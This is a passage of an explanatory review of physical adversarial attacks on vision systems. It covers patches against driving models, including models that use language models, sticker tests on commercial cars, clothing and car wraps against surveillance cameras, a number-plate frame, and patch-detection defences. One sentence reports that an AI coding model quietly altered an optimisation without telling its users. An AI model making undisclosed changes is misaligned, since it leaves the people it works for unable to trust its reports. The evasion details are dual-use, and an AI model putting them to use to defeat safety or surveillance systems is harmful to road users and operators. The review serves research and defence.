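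Distance matters for appearing attacks too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake stop signs in another simulator. Earlier designs never made the car stop, but a new one did in every trial. The detector recognised the new design from further away, which gave the car time to react.

### End-to-end driving models

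In many newer driving systems, an end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a planned path or driving commands. These systems have no separate sign detector and tracker, so the tracker's four-detection and six-miss rules don't apply. Other parts of the system may still correct the model's errors.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patches on a simulated road and tested them on three complete driving systems from a public competition. They could inspect each system's neural network but didn't use knowledge of the rest of its software. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane failed on the two systems whose steering results the paper describes. These patches changed the direction the network predicted, but the steering controller or rules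 based on GPS position overrode the prediction. When the researchers switched off one system's GPS rules, the car left its lane. The team also disabled the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which favoured the attacker.

Models can also differ in how much a patch affects them. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) digitally pasted a patch onto other vehicles in recorded traffic scenes and tested four planners they could fully inspect. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random pattern raised it to 2.2%. For GTRS-Dense, which scores possible paths for safety, the patch raised the rate from 0.7% to 2.9%. The benchmark calculates collisions from the path the planner chooses in a recorded scene, so the car cannot correct its course as new images arrive.

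*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on a simulated bus shelter and a billboard against three driving models that use language models to interpret the scene. Under attack, the models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The errors lasted for six to eight consecutive frames sampled half a second apart, much longer than independent errors would be expected to last. In those roughly three or four seconds, a car at 30 km/h would travel about 25 metres or more. The study measured only the models' recommendations, so it doesn't show how often a car would crash.

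In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) did measure how the car behaved, using an appearing attack. They optimised a picture of a red flower so that YOLOv5 would report a stop sign, then put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. They targeted SimLingo, another driving system that uses a language model. It was the only system they tried that reliably stopped at stop signs and kept going when there were none.

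The car never stopped in ten runs for one pedestrian wearing the whole picture, and it didn't stop for two standing side by side with half of it each. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs. It also stopped in three of ten when they wore the ordinary flower picture, and in one of ten when they wore plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that a false sign has to stay in view than that its pattern has to be optimised.

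## Sign stickers tested on commercial cars

The researchers who simulated a driving system could choose its detector, tracker and braking rules. In a production car this software is secret, so an attacker has to build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, tested whether attacks transfer to commercial cars. Most of the attacks had no effect, but two fooled one car every time.

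### Thirty combinations on four cars

The team took three published hiding attacks, optimised them on two surrogate models and applied them to stop signs and speed-limit signs. They then drove four production car models towards the altered signs, with three runs for each combination of attack, surrogate, sign and car. They tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations, presumably because not every car reads both kinds of sign.

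Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three runs about a third of the time. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, which would be very unlikely if these attacks worked even 5% of the time on average. The two successes are less certain, since an attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs about 12% of the time.

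One of the three attacks was FTE, which was also tested on the simulated car. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced FTE, assumes that the attacker has no access to the car's sign-recognition system and can only alter the sign. The road test therefore matches the conditions FTE was designed for. The 2022 paper also demonstrates FTE on a real car. According to the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, one attack in that paper hides a 40 speed-limit sign from "a brand-new vehicle" and another makes the vehicle misread it. In the 2025 tests, no attack on a speed-limit sign worked on any car.

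The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% has more than one cause, because the two figures measure different things. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, counted the video frames in which a known detector missed the sign. The road tests measured whether a complete commercial system missed the sign, and such a system can still detect a sign after missing it in many frames.

### How a car remembers a sign

Commercial systems often have what the team calls spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if a lorry blocks the view in the meantime.

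The team could not read the cars' software, so they tested for this memory by letting a car detect a sign, taking the sign out of its view, and watching whether the car kept displaying it. Three of the four cars had spatial memory.

Spatial memory of this kind is harder to defeat than the tracker in the simulated car, which deleted a sign after six misses in a row. A car with spatial memory keeps a sign it has detected, however many frames it then misses, so a patch that starts to work after the first detection is useless. The printed patch in the *AdROD* road test hid a stop sign only within 12 metres, and a car with spatial memory would already have stored the sign by then.

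Memory has the opposite effect on appearing attacks, because the car also keeps a false sign once it has detected one. Suppose there are $n$ moments during the approach at which the car could detect a sign, and the attack works at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the moments are independent and one detection is enough for the car to store the sign, the chances of success over the whole approach are

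$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. When the team re-evaluated older attacks with measures that account for memory, some results contradicted claims in the original papers.

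These percentages depend heavily on the two assumptions. A cautious system might wait for several detections in a row before it stores a sign, as Apollo's tracker does before it starts a track. The patch's results at different moments can also be correlated, for example if the light makes it work throughout one approach and fail throughout another. The table shows how much these two factors change the result for the same two attacks.

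| When the car stores a sign | Hiding, 90% at each moment | Appearing, 10% at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| After one detection, independent moments | 35% | 65% |
| After two in a row, independent moments | 92% | 8% |
| After four in a row, independent moments | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| After one detection, all moments alike | 90% | 10% |

In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang says that memory makes it harder to hide a sign but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The first row of the table shows why. But requiring even two detections in a row would largely remove this advantage. The road tests did not include any appearing attacks, so it is still unknown how easily a fake sign would fool these four cars.

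### Memory or poor transfer

Memory does not seem to be the main reason the attacks failed. If it were, the car without memory should have been the easiest to fool, but no attack ever fooled it, and the car that two attacks fooled in every run had memory.

The attacks on the car without memory must have failed for another reason, most likely poor transfer, since the carmaker's detector probably differs from both surrogates in its design and training images. The same could be true of the other cars, because a detector that is barely affected by a patch will still recognize the sign whether or not the car has a memory.

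The two successful attacks, by contrast, must have transferred very well. If the car has ten independent opportunities to detect the sign in each run, a patch would have to work about 98% of the time at each one to have a 50% chance of hiding the sign throughout three runs. This assumes that the car stores the sign after one detection; a car that requires several would be easier to fool.

Memory may still have stopped some attacks on the other two cars that had it. The paper calls memory only "one potential major factor". To test whether an attack failed because of memory or because the patch didn't transfer, researchers could park a car at several fixed distances from an altered sign, clearing its memory each time. If the car detected the sign at every distance, the patch did not transfer. If it detected the sign at only one or two distances, memory would explain why the attack failed on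 a moving car.

Early work on sign stickers was more optimistic about surrogates. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, the first version of the RP2 paper, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker full access to the classifier. They considered this realistic because an attacker can usually build a similar model by probing the real one and observing its responses. The 2025 results show that a surrogate chosen without such feedback is often not similar enough, but they don't show how well an attacker would do after probing the car.

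### Slow drives in sunshine

The team drove at 5 mph in sunny weather. The low speed gives the car more chances to detect the sign, because it takes about 20 seconds to cover the last 45 metres instead of 4 seconds at 25 mph, and its camera records five times as many frames. If a car stores a sign after one detection, it only has to detect the sign in one of those frames.

Late detections also matter less at low speed. With the braking strength used in the simulation, a car at 5 mph can stop in less than half a metre, while one at 25 mph needs about 10 metres. A patch that delays detection until the car is 5 metres away would be harmless at 5 mph but could be dangerous at 25 mph. For both reasons, the road tests may understate what the same stickers could do at normal speeds.

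The effect of the sunshine is harder to predict. In Schack and colleagues' experiments, one printed patch worked better as the light became brighter, while another failed in a bright room because the camera overexposed it. The results don't cover rain, dusk or headlights.

Four car models are also a small sample of the cars on the road, and a software update could make any of them more or less vulnerable. The 6.67% average is misleading for owners of the car that was fooled, because two published attacks hid a stop sign from it in every run.

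### An attacker with the same car

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The researchers had no access to the car's software, so they built a process for producing printable signs and evaluating them without it. They made the changes less noticeable by fitting them to the design of speed-limit signs.

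Both results can be true. Some signs can fool at least one commercial car, as the 2019 study found, even if the three attacks tested in 2025 rarely fool four others. The studies also had different aims, since the 2019 signs had to be misread rather than missed. Memory may even help such an attack if the car stores the wrong speed limit and keeps it until it has passed the sign.

An attacker with a particular target could buy or rent the same car model and try many designs. If each design independently had a 1 in 15 (6.67%) chance of working, the average in the 2025 tests, 20 designs would give a 75% chance that at least one works. This overstates the attacker's odds against most cars, because both successes came from one function of one car. If a detector resists all patches from ordinary surrogates, trying more of them would not help much. Still, the 6.67% average applies to an attacker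 who never tests the patch on the target, and someone planning serious harm would have good reason to test it.

### Real roads with research models

Other studies have used real signs, and in one case a production car, without testing the car's own software. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) used a Tesla Model Y as the victim's vehicle, but only to carry a dashcam. The researchers sent the dashcam's video to a computer that ran research models. They applied fluorescent ink to a traffic sign on a closed road and lit it with an ultraviolet lamp 2 metres away.

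The hiding attack weakened as the surroundings got brighter. At 200 lux, about as bright as a dimly lit room, it hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 91.6% of frames. At 3,000 lux, which is still much dimmer than full daylight, the rate was 31.5%. The appearing attack's success rate fell only from 98.3% to 89.6%. Appearing attacks were therefore more reliable than hiding attacks in this experiment, even before accounting for any effect of memory.

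More recent physical tests have also used research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attached two printed RP2 bars to a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and tested four classifiers at each distance. Without the paper's defence, the classifiers read the sign correctly in only 6 of the 16 cases. Training them with the defence raised this to 12. But the greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which is too short for a car travelling at 25 mph to stop at a stop sign, although a car can still adjust its speed after passing a speed-limit sign.

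In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patches under traffic lights to make convolutional detectors report a red light as green. They demonstrated attacks on a mobile traffic light in a laboratory and on fixed ones in a test area. Spatial memory should protect a car less well against these attacks than against attacks on stop signs, because a traffic light changes colour and the car has to keep checking it rather than rely on an old detection.

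### Covering or removing the sign

Even a patch that fools a car reliably may be of little use to an attacker, because there are simpler ways to tamper with a sign. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who made the comparison with a knocked-over stop sign, also suggest putting a bag over the sign or covering it with a picture of another one. They warn that an adversarial sign takes effort and expertise and "may not always transfer successfully" to the system in a real car. The 28 failed combinations support this warning. A bag doesn't depend on transfer, and Menon (2026) notes in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that sign recognition may fail when something covers the sign or the sensor.

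The difference in cost is small. Wang told UC Irvine that the stickers require only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. Reliability differs more, because someone choosing one of the 30 tested combinations at random would have had a 1 in 15 chance of picking one that worked.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make the same argument about attacks on machine learning in general. They cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and say this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In their 2023 conference slides, they report searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They expect a real attacker to choose the easiest method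 that achieves the goal.

They also found that researchers seldom estimate this cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort. Researchers usually count the queries an attacker sends to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

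This evidence is weaker for road signs than for online fraud. The case studies in the slides come from phishing and spam, where attackers want to make money and can try again at almost no cost. The empty search result is also hard to interpret, because people may not recognise a successful sticker attack. If a car runs a stop sign with graffiti on it, investigators may blame the driver or an ordinary software error. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients.

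The usual reply to the sabotage argument is that a patch can leave human drivers unaffected. Evtimov and colleagues made their stickers look like common vandalism or abstract art because a road sign is in public view, where anyone may notice a change. SlashGear's *Confusing Autonomous Cars Might Be Worryingly Easy* reports the team's explanation that people quickly notice and fix a missing sign. Police and road crews may not recognise a subtle change as dangerous. In the later version of the paper, Eykholt and colleagues add that random graffiti on road signs is common.

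A less suspicious pattern may also be less effective. In Evtimov and colleagues' first tests, stickers that looked like abstract art made a classifier misread a stop sign under every condition tested, while those that looked like graffiti did so in two thirds of cases. Gilmer and colleagues consider even these stickers "far from subtle". But a conspicuous pattern can stay in place if the people who see it think it is harmless.

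Other attacks are much harder for people to notice. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and interfere with sign recognition only when a car's headlights shine on them at night. Another attack uses flickering LEDs to create stripes that the camera records but people cannot see. The sabotage objection applies less to these methods than to printed stickers, but they require special materials or roadside equipment, which weakens the argument that such attacks are cheap and easy.

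The strength of this reply depends on the attacker's aim. Removing a sign is more reliable for someone who wants to cause accidents of any kind. A patch suits someone who wants to harm a particular car model or its maker's reputation, or who needs the attack to last for weeks. The 2025 tests suggest that patches can be very selective, since two of them worked on one car and no attack worked on the other three. That would help an attacker who was targeting one manufacturer, but not one who wanted to disrupt automated cars in general.

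Appearing attacks have simple alternatives too. An attacker who wants a car to stop can put up an ordinary printed stop sign, and Gilmer and colleagues note that shops already sell shirts printed with road signs. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who use electronic displays to show cars fake signs or pedestrians. An optimised pattern is worth the extra work only if the attacker needs people not to recognise it as a sign.

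Gilmer and colleagues say that any self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign, and that this ability would also protect it against attacks that hide the sign, whatever the method. They doubt that making a classifier more robust to tiny changes is worthwhile if it then recognises ordinary signs less well. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* also warns that current defences reduce accuracy, and argues that other design choices can often manage the risk.

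A sticker that hides a stop sign only from a driver-assistance system has a drawback for the attacker, because an attentive driver in the targeted car can still see the sign and brake. Removing the sign deprives both the system and the driver of the warning. The patch's main advantage over sabotage, that it spares human drivers, therefore matters most when the targeted car's driver has stopped watching the road or the car has no driver.

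## Clothing, car wraps and number-plate frames against surveillance cameras

Surveillance cameras are easier targets than the cameras on cars. A camera on a wall or pole stays in one place, so an attacker can estimate its height and angle and optimise a pattern for the views it will record. The attacker also wears the pattern or drives the car carrying it, so they can make it large, keep it clean and replace it when a better one appears. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control which cars pass it or how they approach.

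People also have a clearer motive for using adversarial patterns against surveillance cameras. A saboteur can simply remove a stop sign, but a person who wants to cross a square without a computer logging it has fewer simple options. Wilmore (2026) reports in *No Recognition* that Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, began designing patterned clothing after he worried that cameras might record who attended a protest. Swearingen notes that people can already wear masks to conceal their identity. But a mask hides only the face, and a person detector can still find and follow the body.

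In one respect, a surveillance system is harder to fool than a car's detector. A patch on a stop sign has to work for the few seconds before the car must brake, whereas a person may spend minutes in front of a camera, turning and changing pose. The camera's operator can also keep the footage and search it again later.

### Printed clothes under a raised camera

Huang and colleagues designed AdvSerial for cameras that view pedestrians from above. They optimised the pattern on ordinary photographs, on 3D models of people in random poses, and on rendered sequences of eight frames. In the sequences, a detection counts for more the longer the person had gone undetected, so the optimisation favours long gaps over scattered misses. The pattern covers about 85% of the body, which makes it closer to a full outfit than to a patch on a shirt.

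The team printed the clothes and used a commercial surveillance camera, 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, to film people wearing them. They optimised and tested the main version on the same detector, YOLOv5n, which is the smallest YOLOv5 model. The detector's confidence fell below 0.5 in 392 of 525 images, which the paper reports as an attack success rate of 74.8%. Average confidence fell from 84% to 39%.

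The result depended heavily on what the person was doing. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector still found the person. It found them in every frame when they wore ordinary clothes.

| Movement | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 16.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Standing | 8.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Running | 48.9% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| Turning | 21.7% | 23.4% | 17.6% |
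| Swinging the arms | 61.3% | 52.2% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 53.3% | 57.4% | 35.6% |

AdvSerial was no better than the older AdvTexture at hiding a person who stood still from the detector, but it was much better at hiding people who moved. The comparison may favour AdvSerial, because the paper doesn't report whether the team also optimised the older patterns on YOLOv5n. The figures also come from only ten videos, and neighbouring frames in a video are very similar.

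Surveillance cameras mostly record people walking, and AdvSerial performed worst when the wearer was walking. A person takes about 18 seconds to walk from 30 metres away to 5 metres, and this camera records roughly 450 frames in that time. At a detection rate of 36%, the detector would still find the person in about 160 of them.

Viewing angle also mattered. At 3 metres, the YOLOv5 pattern hid the wearer in over 80% of frames from the front and sides but did worse from some rear angles. The YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 versions almost never worked from a few rear angles. In the same paper's simulation, however, the success rate from behind was 95% or more.

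Two of the paper's simulations also give conflicting results for cameras that look steeply down. In one, the success rate was close to 100% at all angles up to 60 degrees and fell to 57% when the camera was almost directly overhead, where the head and shoulders cover much of the pattern. In the other, with the camera at 60 degrees and a similar distance, the YOLOv5 pattern hid the person in only 35% of images on a sunny day, compared with 67% on a clear night and 69% in fog. But in those night and fog conditions, the detector also missed people without the pattern in 31% and 26% of images, compared with 6% in sunshine. Huang and colleagues suggest that cameras tilted down by more than 45 degrees offer some natural protection, although their first simulation shows almost no protection until the angle passes 60 degrees.

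In the main physical tests, the team optimised the clothes against the same detector it then tested them on. As described earlier, AdvSerial had little or no effect on one of three newer YOLO models, and its success on Deformable DETR varied widely. Operators are therefore much less exposed than these figures suggest if the attacker does not know which detector they use.

### From missed detections to lost tracks

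Whether 160 scattered detections reveal a person depends on how the system uses them. An intruder alarm may need only one, but a system that records where each person goes also needs a tracker. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers that work in different ways. The table gives the failure rate they reported for each, which seems to be the share of frames in which the tracker had lost the person.

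| Tracker | Ordinary appearance | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% |
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% |

The trackers ByteTrack and DeepSORT depend on boxes from a detector. ByteTrack can also use boxes with low scores, which ought to help it follow a partly hidden person, but AdvSerial pushed the scores below even ByteTrack's lower limit. QDTrack compares the appearance of objects over time and could make up for many of the missed detections. The older AdvReal pattern disrupted QDTrack more than AdvSerial did.

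SiamRPN++ works without a detector. It takes an image of the target at the start and looks for a match in later frames, so clothing that hides the wearer from a detector makes little difference. The clothing may even help the tracker, since an unusual outfit should be easy to match from one frame to the next. The rates for SiamRPN++ are consistent with a 130-frame video in which it lost the person for eight frames with AdvSerial and six without.

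But SiamRPN++ needs a person or another program to point out the target first. If a person detector does this automatically, the clothes could still prevent tracking from starting. The 6% therefore applies to a person the system has already found, such as one a guard has marked on the screen.

With DeepSORT, the longest gap in tracking grew from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds at the real camera's frame rate. Someone walking would cover about 4 metres in that time, and the tracker may then treat them as a new person. The average number of identity changes rose from 1.0 to 1.8 with DeepSORT and to 2.1 with ByteTrack. AdvSerial is therefore a greater threat to a system that follows people than to an alarm that responds to a single detection.

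Sparse4D-v3, a driving model that combines several cameras and uses earlier frames, missed 36% of people without a pattern and 66% with AdvSerial. An adversarial T-shirt from 2020 reached 65%, so optimising over sequences brought little benefit against this model.

### A frame around the number plate

A driver can use a much smaller pattern. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested SPAR, a printed frame that surrounds a number plate without covering any of it. They argue, based on their own reading of the statute and earlier cases, that this makes the frame legal in Texas, where the law forbids stickers and coatings that interfere with reading the plate.

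SPAR targets fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader in which a YOLOv9 detector finds the plate and a small transformer then reads the characters inside the detected box. SPAR interferes with both steps by lowering the detector's confidence and enlarging the box, so that the transformer receives part of the frame's pattern along with the characters.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy made one version of the frame to prevent correct readings and another to make the system report a particular false number, which differed from the real one by two characters. The first reduced correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60.0% in full sunlight. These are relative reductions, so if the system had read 80 of 100 plates correctly without the frame, a 60% reduction would leave 32. The second version produced the chosen false number in 13.8% of photographs overall and 17.8% at dusk.

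A false reading can harm other drivers. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, notes that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after plate cameras matched their plates incorrectly. A number-plate frame that works in one photograph out of seven would be unreliable for implicating a particular driver, but it could still add false sightings to a database.

The researchers photographed the plate from 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side. They also flew a drone at distances of 1 to 10 metres and heights of 0.5 to 3.5 metres. They used distance correlation to measure how strongly the number of wrong characters depended on the camera's position. This measure is 0 when two quantities are independent and at most 1. The table shows the results.

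| Camera position | No frame | With the two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.54 | 0.48 and 0.54 |
| Angle | 0.14 | 0.11 and 0.16 |

Chance alone could produce values up to about 0.15, so angle made little or no difference with or without a frame. The results don't suggest that SPAR works only from straight ahead. Distance mattered a great deal in every case, largely because the plate reader makes more errors on distant plates even without a frame. But the statistic describes how the reader's errors vary, not how much the frame adds to them, so it can't show whether SPAR halves correct readings at 10 feet, at 40 feet or at both.

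Light had a clearer effect. When the researchers photographed the plate at night with a flash, the version of the frame meant to prevent readings increased correct readings by 35%. Number plates reflect light back towards its source, so the characters stood out brightly while the paper frame did not. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the frame helped the detector find the plate, because they had optimised the frame to make the detector draw a box around it.

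This is a serious limitation, because plate cameras may use infrared light, and printed colours that contrast in daylight may look alike in infrared. Chemello (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* that cameras sold by Flock Safety, a supplier to many US police departments, can use infrared. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list infrared cameras among the problems they left for future work.

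The main comparison was with a plate that had no frame, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary colourful frame would reduce correct readings. The digital tests provide some evidence on this. The full method reduced correct readings by 72.5%. The reduction was about 45% when the team left out the smoothness term, and about the same when they optimised the frame without realistic changes of perspective. The details of the pattern therefore mattered, although even the poorer frames had a considerable effect.

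SPAR is also a white-box attack on one plate, one car and one program. It carried over to a larger version of the same YOLOv9 detector, lowering its confidence by 14.2% on average, compared with 20.5% for the smaller one. Kalidasu and Ganapathy make no claim about other systems, and chose not to test commercial ones for fear of enabling harm. Defeating the plate reader may not be enough, since Flock's cameras can keep a car under surveillance without its plate, according to Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026).

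### A patterned car and a Flock camera

Swearingen tried to hide the whole car. In August 2026, he presented his project, noRecognition, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reported that he and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said. Cluley wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

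Donut Media's later video showed a more limited success, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). The camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says that it saves a picture only at 75% confidence or higher. When the pattern covered only the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

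This is still notable because the camera was commercial and its software was not simply one of the open-source models used in most studies. But the accounts describe only one car and one camera, without giving the number of passes, distances or speeds, and they mention no test with a plain wrap over the same bodywork and windows. Covering the windows hides one of the features that make a car recognizable, so a plain wrap might have worked too, just as plain control patches accounted for most of the success in Shrestha and colleagues' aerial tests.

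Swearingen's other claims rest on what he has told reporters. He says his system has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection models he tried. According to TechSpot, some of these models are used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. A pattern that defeats one of these models may not defeat the companies' finished products, which may use different versions of the models and add other software.

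In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem for me" but says he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. His account agrees with the transfer experiments. If he can't find such a pattern with access to all 11 models, someone who buys a T-shirt to defeat an unknown camera has little reason to expect it to work.

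A car with a reliable wrap might escape an automatic search but still attract the attention of passing police officers. Carscoops points out that a person could pick the patterned Yaris out of a million other cars. The driver also can't see properly through covered windows.

### The cost of making a pattern

SPAR and noRecognition are better evidence that patterns have become easier to make than that the patterns work on commercial cameras. Apruzzese and colleagues found that studies of adversarial attacks rarely state what the attacks cost. Kalidasu and Ganapathy limited themselves to 100 dollars and spent about half of it on professional printing. They took 300 photographs of their own car, and one person marked the corners of the plate in all of them within several hours.

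They also had ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet write all the code from general instructions, such as to make a tool for marking the corners of plates. The models suggested the two techniques that turned out to matter most, both already well known in computer vision. One model also made a small change to the optimisation without telling them.

This weakens the argument that adversarial patterns demand too much expertise for an ordinary attacker. An attacker still has to obtain the target's software, and the 100 dollars didn't cover evaluation. The attacker won't know whether the frame works without testing it against the actual camera.

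Computing power can also be an obstacle. Swearingen told Wilmore that his search would have taken about seven years on his home computer, but that a machine provided through a local start-up programme cut this to three months. Huang and colleagues optimised AdvSerial on a single high-end graphics processor. These resources are modest for a company or a criminal group, but not for everyone who might want to avoid a camera.

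### Schneier's objection

People can already buy clothing marketed as protection from cameras. Swearingen sought 5,000 dollars through crowdfunding for a range that includes T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, and had raised more than 40,000 by the time Fast Company Middle East described the campaign. The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned against relying on such products.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier worries that clothes meant to defeat facial recognition are mostly "security theater". He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing, and even after testing, a new version of the software might remove the protection. His comments concern facial recognition, which tries to identify a person, whereas a person detector only establishes that someone is there.

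Both points also apply to person detectors. AdvSerial seems to have been tested far more than most such products, but even with it, YOLOv5n found a walking person in a third of frames. The earlier results on retrained and newer detectors support his worry about updates.

Stored footage makes evasion harder because the patterns don't stop a camera from recording, and an operator who keeps the video can run a better detector on it later. A protester would need the pattern to defeat software that didn't exist on the day of the protest. A burglar who only wants to keep an alarm silent for five minutes doesn't have this problem unless investigators later search the recording.

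Wearers also can't easily tell when a pattern has failed, because the camera gives them no sign. Someone who attends a demonstration only because they have the clothing could be worse off for having bought it. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well they work.

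### Software that looks for patches

Camera operators can add software that finds a patch and removes it from the image before the detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences. They used 13 attacks to make 94 patches for 11 detectors, with full access to each detector, and pasted the patches onto photographs of people.

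Detectors without a defence had an average AP of 30.7% for people against the patches. A DETR-type transformer did worst, with 4.6%. For four of the defences, the table gives the average AP across detectors and the lowest AP against any one patch.

| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |

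NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches instead of people. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ from ordinary images. PAD divides the image into regions and looks for ones that don't belong, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video.

The best defences therefore recover much of the lost performance, at least against patches their designers could have anticipated. Unfamiliar patches are harder to defend against. With NAPGuard, AP was 52% on AdvCloak and 50% on AdvTshirt, two patches missing from the benchmark's training data. Retraining NAPGuard on the team's larger collection of patches, which also lacked those two, raised AP to 73% and 71%. Operators can thus improve a defence without having seen the exact pattern an attacker will wear.

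Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres away, in different light and from different angles. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on these photographs too, except PAD, which sometimes misidentified people as patches. The defences performed worst within 30 degrees of a frontal view, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

An attacker who knows about the defence can design a patch to evade it. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks evaded several of the defences, and SAC was especially easy to defeat. PAD resisted them better, partly because its complexity makes it hard to optimise against. A natural-looking pattern can also avoid notice, but it tends to hide people less well. One such patch, made with an image generator, left AP at 71% without any defence, and NAPGuard raised it by only 3 points.

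AdvSerial almost completely avoided detection by NAPGuard while remaining a strong attack. Huang and colleagues ran NAPGuard on 525 real photographs of each pattern. It flagged 378 of the T-SEA photographs and 352 of the AdvReal ones, but only one of AdvSerial. They credit the smooth joins between repeats of their pattern, which leave none of the sharp edges that NAPGuard often detects. They had already identified those edges as a weakness, so they designed the pattern partly with this defence in mind. They didn't test NutNet, or a version of NAPGuard retrained on a wider range of patterns.

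Finding the clothes might not be enough. Most of these defences cover or alter the patch, which helps when a square of cardboard hides part of a person's chest. But covering a pattern that extends over 85% of the body would also remove most of the person from the image. Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more easily, but detectors recover less well after the patches are removed. For a pattern this large, an operator would probably do better to raise an alarm whenever the pattern is found. That would be impractical if false alarms were frequent, and the AdvSerial paper doesn't report how often NAPGuard flags ordinary clothes.
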